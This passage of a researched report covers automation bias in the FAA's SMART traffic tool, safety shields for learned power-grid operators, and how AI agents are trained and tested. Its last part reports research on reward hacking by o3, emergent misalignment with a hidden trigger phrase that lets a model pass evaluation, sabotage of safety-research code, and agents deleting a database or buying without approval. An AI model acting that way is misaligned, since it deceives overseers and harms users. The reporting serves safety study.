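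Her argument complicates a hope expressed by Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union. At a modernization event in April, he said that technology would handle more of the routine work and leave controllers more of the critical work (KIOS, *'We can do better,' FAA head says of work to update U.S*, 2026). That would relieve overworked staff, but routine work is also how people practise for critical moments. With SMART, traffic managers are more at risk of losing that practice than controllers, who still separate aircraft themselves.

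In their 2010 review of the experimental evidence, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished two kinds of mistake. People make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A traffic manager might miss a growing storm because SMART did not flag it, or approve a route SMART suggested through a storm that is visible on her own weather display.

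They found that over-reliance is worst when people have several tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevents it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events. Those whose aid failed to report the same events responded correctly to only 59 per cent, although their instruments were accurate and showed everything they needed.

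More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That gap is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors harmed only the diagnoses of the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large.

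The trial compared bad advice only with good advice, so it doesn't show that doctors would do better without AI. Diagnosing a written case is also very different from routing aircraft around a storm. But the doctors still missed some errors after their training, so a short course may not be enough to make staff reliable at checking AI advice.

There is also some evidence of lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain part of the drop.

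### Making the check effective

A reviewer needs time to check the advice. SMART can allow more time than a car that hands control back to its driver, because many of its recommendations concern flights that have not yet left. This advantage shrinks on a stormy afternoon, when many recommendations arrive together and traffic managers are busiest. Over-reliance is also worst under these conditions.

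She also needs information that does not come from the tool. The FAA's chief technology officer told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the older system would often rule out a route that SMART, with better weather data, shows to be usable. SMART may well be right in most of these cases, but the disagreement is useful because it prompts somebody to look again. The FAA is replacing the old traffic software, and unless it keeps a separate forecast, reviewers may eventually have only SMART's weather data to judge its advice by.

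To keep their skills, traffic managers would have to plan some traffic without the tool, in a simulator or on quiet days. This would use up some of the time that SMART saves, but it would also prepare staff for an outage. In the same sessions, the FAA could measure how often managers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones. Airport security already tests its X-ray screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags.

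The reviewer must also be free to refuse. Local facility leaders can reject SMART's suggestions, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. In the October letter, lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can still override a recommendation after their leaders have accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. People may not use a formal right to refuse if doing so could hurt their careers. The lawmakers who wrote in November cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about SMART; the agency declined to comment to CNA. Managers could also discourage refusals unintentionally by treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of success.

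These conditions apply equally to power grid operators who take a computer's advice and to officials who approve automated decisions about benefits.

### How a bad plan could still cause harm

The FAA presents SMART mainly as a tool for reducing delays and cancellations, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. But its plans can also affect safety by changing how much work controllers have. For example, SMART might misjudge a storm and recommend sending 20 more flights through the airspace of a controller who is already busy. Even if each route is acceptable by itself and she keeps every aircraft apart, she has 20 more pilots to talk to and less time to notice if one of them misunderstands an instruction.

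The sum above treats each recommendation as a separate chance of error, but one wrong forecast can affect every flight near the storm. A reviewer who looks at the reroutes one at a time might approve all 20 without noticing their combined effect. She would also need to see the total number of flights expected for each controller.

The FAA treats workload as a safety matter. In November 2025, during a government shutdown in which controllers worked without pay, the FAA (2025) announced a temporary 10 per cent cut in flights at 40 busy airports. In the order behind the cuts, the agency wrote that staff shortages were causing fatigue and increasing risk. SMART could help, since it takes account of staffing and can spread flights out before a controller has too many. But it could also do harm if the staffing figures are out of date or the FAA uses the extra capacity to fit in more flights.

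In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National, killing 67 people, even though people were responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART was not yet an FAA tool, so the collision is not evidence about its accuracy. But FOX 5 DC's *FAA official acknowledges warning signs before deadly DCA crash* reports that Bedford called the airspace arrangement "a bad design" and told senators the FAA had data showing this beforehand. His written statement, *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, adds that the agency failed to act on the data. The people in charge that night had little room for error because of a plan that others had made long before.

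## Power grids: a learned operator behind a fixed safety check

Grid operators who doubt a computer's advice can't delay a decision the way air traffic managers often can by keeping flights on the ground. Electricity flows the moment people use it, and an overloaded line may leave only minutes to act. Researchers have therefore tried to train software to operate a grid itself. A fixed program called a safety shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that would break a stated limit. If the shield works, a bad choice by the software should not overload the grid.

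### The operator's task

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines that carries power from generating stations to towns and factories. Its operators have to keep supply equal to demand at every moment. When people use more power than the stations produce, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. Even small imbalances can lead to blackouts, as Mulligan explains in *The power grid is breaking. Can it fix itself?*

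Automatic controls on the generators correct most imbalances between supply and demand within seconds. Keeping the lines within their limits takes more judgement. A line heats up and sags as it carries more current, so each has a limit on how much it can carry. Power divides among all the available routes according to their electrical properties, so operators can only steer it indirectly, by raising output at one station and lowering it at another, or by opening and closing switches to change how the lines connect.

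They must also prepare for equipment to fail. Under the N-1 rule, a grid with N components must keep working if any one of them fails. Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 210 megawatts (MW). Each carries 70 MW, which is within its limit of 100 MW. If a tree knocks out one line, the other two must carry 105 MW each. Protective equipment disconnects one of them to prevent damage. The last line then has to carry all 210 MW, so it disconnects too and the city loses power.

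To obey the N-1 rule, the operator can send no more than 200 MW over these lines, because that is the most any two of them can carry. She has to supply the other 10 MW some other way, even while all the lines are working. After a failure, she usually has about half an hour to rearrange the grid so that it could survive another. A much larger cascade in August 2003 began when a few lines failed in Ohio, and it cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

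### Learning to run a power network

RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, has helped organise a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Entrants submit programs, known as agents, that operate a simulated grid. The first competition ran for six weeks from May 2019 and ended with ten secret test scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The simulated grid had only 20 lines, 11 points of consumption and 5 generators. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the winning team first trained its agent to imitate good choices, then improved it by reinforcement learning.

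The competition at the end of 2020 was much harder and attracted more than 300 participants. As described in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), agents operated all or part of a standard test network in a simulator called Grid2Op, for a week at a time in five-minute steps. At each step, an agent received data on the flow on every line, the production and consumption at every point, and how long each disconnected line had been out.

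The agent could then rearrange the connections inside a substation, which costs almost nothing, or change the output of power stations, which is expensive. It had more than 70,000 possible switching actions. It could not keep switching the same equipment, and had to wait a few hours before reconnecting a failed line. Grid2Op calculated the new flows from the physics of alternating current and disconnected any line that had been overloaded for too long. The week ended if any customer lost power.

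Each agent faced 24 such weeks, and its final score was the average of its weekly scores. It scored −100 for a blackout at the start of the week, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also cutting operating costs. Entrants could compete in two tracks. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents trained on grids that got 10 to 30 per cent of their power from renewable sources, then had to handle mixes they had not seen.

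A team from the Chinese internet company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 points for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability, although it had no background in power systems. The team cut the list of actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to choose among them. In the last stage, an evolutionary algorithm made random changes to the network and kept those that helped it keep the grid running longer. This stage added about 10 points.

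Agents with these scores still failed to prevent many blackouts. In nine of the 24 weeks in the robustness track, every leading agent failed. Nearly all of those weeks were in winter, when demand was highest. That is more than two failures per thousand hours. The organisers chose the weeks to cover a range of difficult problems and added an opponent, so the rate would be lower on an ordinary grid, but no operator could accept a rate close to this one. In the adaptability track, seven weeks remained unfinished, all with 27 or 32 per cent renewable power. Distribution shift can explain only part of this, because 27 per cent was within the range of the training data.

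Learning also added less than the winner's score suggests. The runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49.32 points without machine learning, using a program that simulated up to 200 useful switching actions and picked a good one. The top ten entries in each track, including those that used learning, all tried out actions in the simulator before choosing one, and Marot and colleagues concluded that entrants did not fully trust what their agents had learned.

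### How a shield decides

Those agents used simulation to find the best action. A safety shield uses it to veto bad ones, whatever the agent prefers. It repeats the same steps each time the agent makes a choice:

1. The learned agent looks at the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. A simulator calculates the flow on every line if the operator's equipment carried out that action.
3. The shield compares each flow with the line's limit, less a margin for error.
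4. If every line is within its limit, the action goes ahead. If not, the shield blocks it and substitutes a safer action, such as leaving the grid as it is.

Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW, and the simulator's forecast of its flow can be wrong by up to 5 MW. The shield should pass an action only if

predicted flow + 5 MW ≤ 100 MW

so the highest prediction it can accept is 95 MW. If the agent proposes an action with a predicted flow of 97 MW, the real flow could reach 102, and the shield blocks it. A prediction of 93 MW passes, because the real flow can't exceed 98.

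The guarantee depends on 5 MW being the largest possible error. If it is only a typical error (a standard deviation, with errors that follow a bell curve), a predicted flow of 93 MW has about an 8 per cent chance of turning out to be above 100 MW. To reduce that chance to one in a thousand, the shield would have to block every action with a predicted flow above about 84.5 MW. This would leave much of the line's capacity unused and block many harmless actions. Even at a predicted flow of 97 MW, nearly three out of four blocked actions would have stayed within the limit.

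A shield that enforces the N-1 rule has more to calculate. In the city with three lines, a check of the grid as it stands would accept 70 MW on each line. To find the danger, the shield has to simulate the loss of each line in turn. On a grid with 59 lines, checking one proposed action takes 60 simulations, including one of the intact grid, and comparing 1,000 actions takes 60,000.

Engineers can retrain or replace the learned agent without proving anything new about the shield, as with the Simplex pattern in aircraft control. But Simplex also ensures that its fallback will still work after the action. A shield that checks only one step ahead can approve an action that leaves the grid with no good options five minutes later.

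### A test of the idea

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield of this kind in Grid2Op. The design has two levels. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes an action, and a fixed program simulates it one step ahead and blocks it if any line would be overloaded. Training does not teach the network about the limits; only the shield enforces them. Malik compared this system with an ordinary "flat" learned policy, a shield without the two-level design, and the two-level design without a shield.

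Malik trained the agents on a small grid like the one from 2019. In one test on that grid, a line failed at the start of each run. In a second test, the agents had to operate a larger grid they had never seen, without retraining. A run lasted at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours at five minutes a step. A loading of 1.00 means a line is at its limit.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per run |
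|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Flat policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger, unseen grid | Flat policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Larger, unseen grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Larger, unseen grid | Two-level policy, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
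| Larger, unseen grid | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

Malik concluded that flat policies are brittle, that a shield alone is too cautious, and that combining the two is safe and works on new grids. The outage test supports the first point. The flat policy lasted only a quarter of the time, and adding a shield tripled its survival.

In the same test, the shield failed at its only task, keeping lines within their limits, when it was paired with the flat policy. It blocked about 24 actions a run, yet lines still reached 14 per cent above their limits on average, probably because the outage had already overloaded the grid. A shield can stop an agent from making things worse, but replacing a blocked action with no action doesn't relieve an existing overload.

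With the two-level policy, the shield intervened only once in four runs, so most of the improvement under outages must have come from the policy. Malik did not report how the policy performed under outages without a shield. All 20 of the policy's shielded runs under outages lasted to the end, but by the 3/t rule, with t counted in runs, this shows only that fewer than about 15 per cent of such runs would fail.

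Every controller survived every step on the unseen grid, so survival there can't distinguish the methods. The flat policy, with neither a shield nor a second level, had almost the same peak loading as the full system. The two-level policy without a shield came closest to the limit, so adding the shield helped, but it only reduced peak loading to about the flat policy's level.

This single-author preprint has several inconsistencies. The shield's threshold is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. On the 100 MW line, even the stricter threshold would leave a margin of only 2 MW and would allow the predicted 97 MW that the earlier example blocked. The main description has the shield search for the nearest safe action, but in the appendix it does nothing instead. The larger grid has 59 lines in one passage and 118 connection points in another, although the standard 118-point network has about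 three times that many lines. Malik also doesn't explain how a neural network built for the small grid could read measurements from a bigger one without changes. The charts are missing, and the text still has an instruction to insert them.

The agents also had far fewer actions to choose from than those in the competition. According to the appendix, they could only disconnect a single line or leave the grid alone, whereas Baidu's agent could rearrange substations and adjust power stations. Malik's study clearly describes a shield, but it is weak evidence that a shield would keep a real grid safe.

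### What a shield cannot fix

The shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its simulator. In Malik's tests, the shield used Grid2Op's own model of the grid, so it always had the right information about which lines were in service and how much they could carry. On a real grid, the model can be wrong about both. Suppose two lines supply a town with 100 MW, and the model lists both as working when an open switch has disconnected one. The shield predicts 50 MW on each line, but the connected line carries all 100 MW. A 5 MW margin would not cover that error. An agent trained on the same model would make the same mistake, and the operator's screen would probably also show both lines working.

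The joint US and Canadian investigation of the 2003 blackout found that the regional coordinator's program for working out the state of the grid had lacked correct information about a line. An analyst fixed the problem but forgot to turn the program's automatic updates back on. At the Ohio utility, the alarm software had stopped working and the operators did not know. The first three major lines to fail there were all carrying less than their rated limits when they sagged into trees that had grown too tall. A safety check that compared the flows with those limits would not have intervened.

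A shield also checks only for the dangers its designer specified. Malik's shield mainly checks for overheated lines. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after voltages rose too high and power stations disconnected one after another, which pushed the voltage higher still. A shield that checked only line flows could have allowed actions that made the voltage rise worse. NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, found no product that could choose switching actions while handling heat, voltage and stability together automatically, accurately and at scale.

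A check that looks only one step ahead can also detect an overload too late to prevent it. Suppose the flow on the 100 MW line is rising by 6 MW every five minutes, and a generator that could relieve it takes 20 minutes to start. If the flow is now 70 MW, someone has to start the generator immediately for it to be ready when the flow reaches 94 MW. The one-step shield detects no problem until then, when it predicts a flow of 100 MW for the next step. A generator started at that point would not be ready until the flow had reached 118 MW. Malik acknowledges that overloads can develop slowly and suggests that future versions simulate several steps, though forecasts become less accurate further ahead.

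Sometimes no action is safe. If three lines fail in a storm, every way of arranging the remaining ones may overload something, in which case the shield will reject them all. Operators then deliberately cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Limits on line flows don't determine which customers those should be, since a hospital and a warehouse may use the same amount of power. People have to decide that, though a program can follow a list they drew up beforehand.

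The safety check also covers only one operator's grid, although power flows freely between grids. In *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, RAND researchers describe thousands of simulations in which they increased the number of grid operators using AI. As that number rose, the performance of the whole grid began to slip. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to their neighbours' unexpected moves. Each of those moves might have passed a safety check that covered only the grid of the operator making it.

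### What control rooms use now

The tools in real control rooms recommend actions and leave the switching to people. One of the best known is GridOptions, used by the Dutch transmission grid operator TenneT. It looks for ways to rearrange substations to prevent overloads later the same day or the next. *GridOptions Tool* describes a program that calculates power flows fast enough to screen all the relevant arrangements, then searches for options that do well on several goals at once. Operators have to compare a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of accepting or refusing a single answer. This may give some protection against automation bias.

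The core of GridOptions, which is often called AI, is a search program rather than a system trained on data, so it is closer to the runner-up in the 2020 competition than to the winner. The search is hard because each piece of equipment in a typical substation can connect to either of two metal bars, so ten pieces allow 512 distinct arrangements, and two such substations allow more than 260,000. The best arrangement at noon may also be hard to reach from the one in use at eleven. For these reasons, according to another account of the *GridOptions Tool*, the best possible control of a large grid's layout is still beyond the state of the art.

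Elia Group, which runs grids in Belgium and Germany, is developing a similar tool called ToOp. It searches quickly with a simplified model of the power flows, then checks the results with a full model before proposing anything to operators. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes using machine learning for forecasts and real-time recommendations. Better forecasts would let a shield use a smaller margin. But the 5 MW in the example could then be the error of another learned system, which might be much larger on a day unlike those in its training data.

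Language models are at an earlier stage. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, has proposed eGridGPT, a language model that would assist people in control rooms. PNNL, another government laboratory, is working with Amazon to test AI in a research control room. Because language models can invent answers, the team is trying systems that combine them with explicit knowledge of physics. One of its researchers said the aim is to "augment human oversight", according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The US Energy Department is also funding AI tools to help manage grids and support operators in real time, as Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

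No transmission operator has publicly reported letting a learned system switch its grid without a person's approval. NESO found partly developed tools for choosing switching actions in operation at 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. But it described the tools as confined to test environments or limited support for control rooms, and only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning in them. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* likewise describes the first AI tools in control rooms, including GridOptions, as still only assisting operators. An unreported case is possible, because the evidence is weaker for China than for Europe and North America, and China's State Grid company entered a strong team in the 2020 competition.

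RAND also notes that grid operators have begun to use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, but doesn't say how much of this happens unsupervised. INL's *Transmission Topology Optimization*, a page from a US national laboratory, says that grids already use automatic switching in special protection schemes. If a particular line fails, for example, such a scheme may disconnect a particular generator at once. Engineers study each of these responses in advance, and the same event always produces the same action. Researchers want a learned operator because it would choose its own response to events that nobody had studied, but this also makes it hard to approve.

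The organisers of the L2RPN competitions, Marot and colleagues, envisage the learned operator as an assistant to human operators, and planned their next competition around trust between the two. A shield could still remove the assistant's dangerous recommendations before a person saw them, but that person might then check the rest less carefully.

### The rules

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of electricity. The system's developers must manage risks throughout its life, use suitable data, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. It must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt from most of the requirements unless their design changes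 significantly.

It is not obvious how the Act applies to a shielded grid operator. As adopted in 2024, it counts a part as a safety component if the part performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. A learned agent that switched lines would probably qualify under the second test. The shield clearly performs a safety function, but a program that only follows rules written by people may not count as AI. It is less clear whether a tool like GridOptions would qualify, since it only recommends actions. Developers of grid systems can generally assess their own compliance, and the Act sets no maximum failure rate, so much will depend on what the supporting technical standards require.

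The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers the use of AI with computers that control physical equipment. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of that equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

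Several of its recommendations are relevant to the weaknesses of a shield. Owners should set thresholds at which the system hands control back to conventional automation or to people. Staff should learn to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses, which could expose a wrong measurement that the shield had accepted. Where possible, the control network should send data to the AI without giving it permanent access to the network, so that an attacker who takes over the AI can't reach the switches. This arrangement suits an AI that advises operators much better than one that operates the grid itself.

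CISA also warns that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires, and that most international AI standards were written for office computing. Its guidance is voluntary.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the mandatory rules for power grids in North America. Its work on AI in 2026 has mostly concerned the electricity that AI uses. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes NERC's guideline and alert on large computing sites, whose demand can change very quickly, and its plan to file binding standards with the federal energy regulator by the end of the year. The guideline, alert and planned standards don't cover AI as a grid operator.

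NERC has so far joined an effort to work out what evidence to ask for. It is a founding member of SAFERai.power, a project run by EPRI, the power industry's research institute. The project is meant to produce a list of ways AI can fail on the grid, levels of autonomy with guardrails, and templates for documenting a system's risks, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. NERC's existing standards require transmission operators to staff their real-time desks with people who hold its certificate, and it offers no such certificate for software.

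## General-purpose AI agents: whether training makes their conduct dependable

A general-purpose AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that takes many steps on its own with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. The same model may book a trip and then repair payroll software. The learned grid operators had one job and a fixed list of actions, so a shield could compare each action with a written limit. A general-purpose agent has no such list, and nobody can simulate every action open to it beforehand, so developers try to train good conduct into the model.

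### How developers teach conduct

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. That makes it fluent and knowledgeable. But the collection contains fraud and abuse as well as good advice, so the developer trains the model further.

The simplest method is imitation. People write examples of good replies, or of an agent doing a job well, and training makes similar behaviour more likely. Good examples are expensive, and people often find it easier to judge a reply than to write one, so developers also collect ratings. A rater compares two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second network called a reward model learns to give each reply a score r, so that

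chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two replies have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If reply A scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent of raters would prefer it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Written principles can replace some human raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own replies according to a short list of principles. An AI model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of replies. OpenAI publishes a much longer document, the Model Spec, and has trained its models to reason about the relevant rules before they answer. Agents also practise on tasks that a program can check, such as repairing code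 until it passes a set of tests. This training is easy to expand because no person has to read the results.

A model follows a written principle only as far as training has made it do so, and the developer has to test the model to find out how far that is.

### Why good behaviour in training can mislead

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, including methods the designers never intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might dump it out and collect it again. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported real cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 model hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 runs. In one run, it was asked to write a faster program but instead found the answer the scoring program had already computed and submitted that. On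 a second set of tasks, METR found only 8 hacks in 1,087 runs. The model could usually see how the first set was scored, which probably explains much of the difference.

Misunderstanding what the user wants does not seem to be the cause. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of behaviour, and it answered no every time.

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when it earns its training reward as intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game in which a character runs to the right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

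"Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level. If two aims A and B lead to the same behaviour in all the training cases, those cases fit both equally well, and by Bayes' rule

P(A | training) / P(B | training) = P(A) / P(B)

Training doesn't change the odds between the two aims, however many levels the agent plays, unless some training cases separate them. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the levels helped considerably. But a designer has to think of the difference before she can include it in training, just as the developer of a landing system has to think of scratched windows.

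For an agent, the two aims might be "finish the job" and "finish the job by the means the user has allowed". If no training task gives the agent access to a useful but forbidden tool, either aim will produce perfect behaviour in training.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training on one subject can also change a model's conduct on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, they judged about 20 per cent of its answers misaligned. Some recommended violence or said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

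A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same flawed code after the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security class. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the change. It apparently happened because the assistant in the original examples was deceiving somebody, and the model learned to behave like that kind of assistant more generally.

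In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

Betley and colleagues chose the training data deliberately, and most of the answers were still ordinary. A study at Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), came closer to normal practice. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could cheat on. When it learned to cheat, its conduct also got worse in other ways. In 12 per cent of runs on one test, it tried to sabotage code meant for AI safety research. Further training based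 on ratings of its answers made it behave well in conversation, but the bad conduct persisted in some of its work as an agent, which tests consisting only of conversations would have missed.

They also found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but its other bad behaviour largely disappeared. As with the security class, the model learned something different from the same act when it had permission.

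Developers can often reduce a failure once they have identified it. In August 2026, automated researchers (AI systems that do research) mitigated all ten of the failures chosen as their targets. Such systems could make repairs much faster. But these ten failures were already known, and mitigation makes a failure rarer or milder without necessarily eliminating it. Even if the ten were a random sample of all failures, success on all of them would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with the method not working on about a quarter of failures.

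### Measuring reliability separately from ability

Agents are usually judged by the share of tasks they complete. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this measure leaves out most of what a safety engineer would ask about. They point to agents that did well in internal tests and then failed in use. Replit's agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

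They drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost | Outcomes vary in every model; the kinds of action are steadier than their order |
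| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds when tools fail, data formats change, or the user rephrases the request | Most models cope with failed tools and new formats; rephrasing still causes trouble |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success better than it did; it separates the two better on only one benchmark |
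| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | The newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the commonest breach |

The measure of consistent outcomes can distinguish between agents that have the same accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the researchers average this over all tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 per cent of the time on ten tasks. One always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four, so it scores 1. The other completes each task three times out of five, so it scores (0.2)² = 0.04. A manager can give the four tasks that the first agent fails to a person, but cannot rely on the second agent for any of the ten.

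An agent's reported confidence can mislead in a similar way. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are no help in deciding which jobs to check.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the chance of a breach by its severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits a minor breach (severity 0.25) in 4 per cent of jobs therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 1 per cent. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide the difference between these agents.

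The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers who want refunds or changed bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent tried every task five times. In further tests, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time and altered the data formats.

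Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to do a task.

The trend is flat partly because of how the score works. Two of the three robustness metrics were already near their maximum, and another part of the score rewards agents for taking the same route each time, which an auditor may want but a customer may not care about. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones could be better. Still, outcome consistency had room to improve but remained low, and infrastructure operators would probably care about that metric most.

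Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. This is their response to the common objection that better models will solve the problem by themselves. They recommend demanding more reliability as agents get more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on one job in ten may be a useful assistant to somebody who checks its work, but it can't be left to run anything alone.

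### Success rates over a long job

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, shows a similar gap. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 15 minutes at 80 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80 per cent horizon had not quite doubled. The difference in growth between these two models is larger than usual, since METR found that the two horizons had grown at about the same rate over several years.

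An infrastructure operator would want far more than 80 per cent. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, and on such a curve

h₅₀ / h₉₉ = (h₅₀ / h₈₀)^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ (h₅₀ / h₈₀)^3.3

where h₅₀, h₈₀ and h₉₉ are the horizons at 50, 80 and 99 per cent success. The horizon at 99 per cent comes out at about 38 seconds for the older model and 7 seconds for the newer one. These figures are extrapolations, and METR has too few tasks, some with faults of their own, to measure such high success rates directly. But they show how little a long horizon at 50 per cent reveals about near-certain success.

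Long jobs are hard partly because small errors accumulate. If an agent has to get 70 steps right, and each has a 99 per cent chance of success, then

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.50

With a 99.9 per cent chance at each step,

0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 0.93

If each step becomes ten times less likely to fail, a job that failed half the time will fail about one time in 14.

Both sums assume that steps are independent and that any error ruins the job, which is often untrue of real work. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong overall, but all its errors occur in the tenth of jobs that involve unfamiliar software, where it gets 10 per cent of steps wrong. It then completes all the other jobs and almost none of these, so its success rate is about 90 per cent instead of 50. An agent can also notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects nine errors out of ten before they do damage, getting 99 per cent of steps right is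 as good as getting 99.9 per cent right without corrections. But the results can also be worse than calculated, for example when an agent misreads a file early on and bases every later decision on that mistake.

Some errors can't be repaired. An agent can rewrite a paragraph repeatedly, but it may not be able to restore a deleted database or reconnect a hospital.

### Agents beyond their limits in 2026

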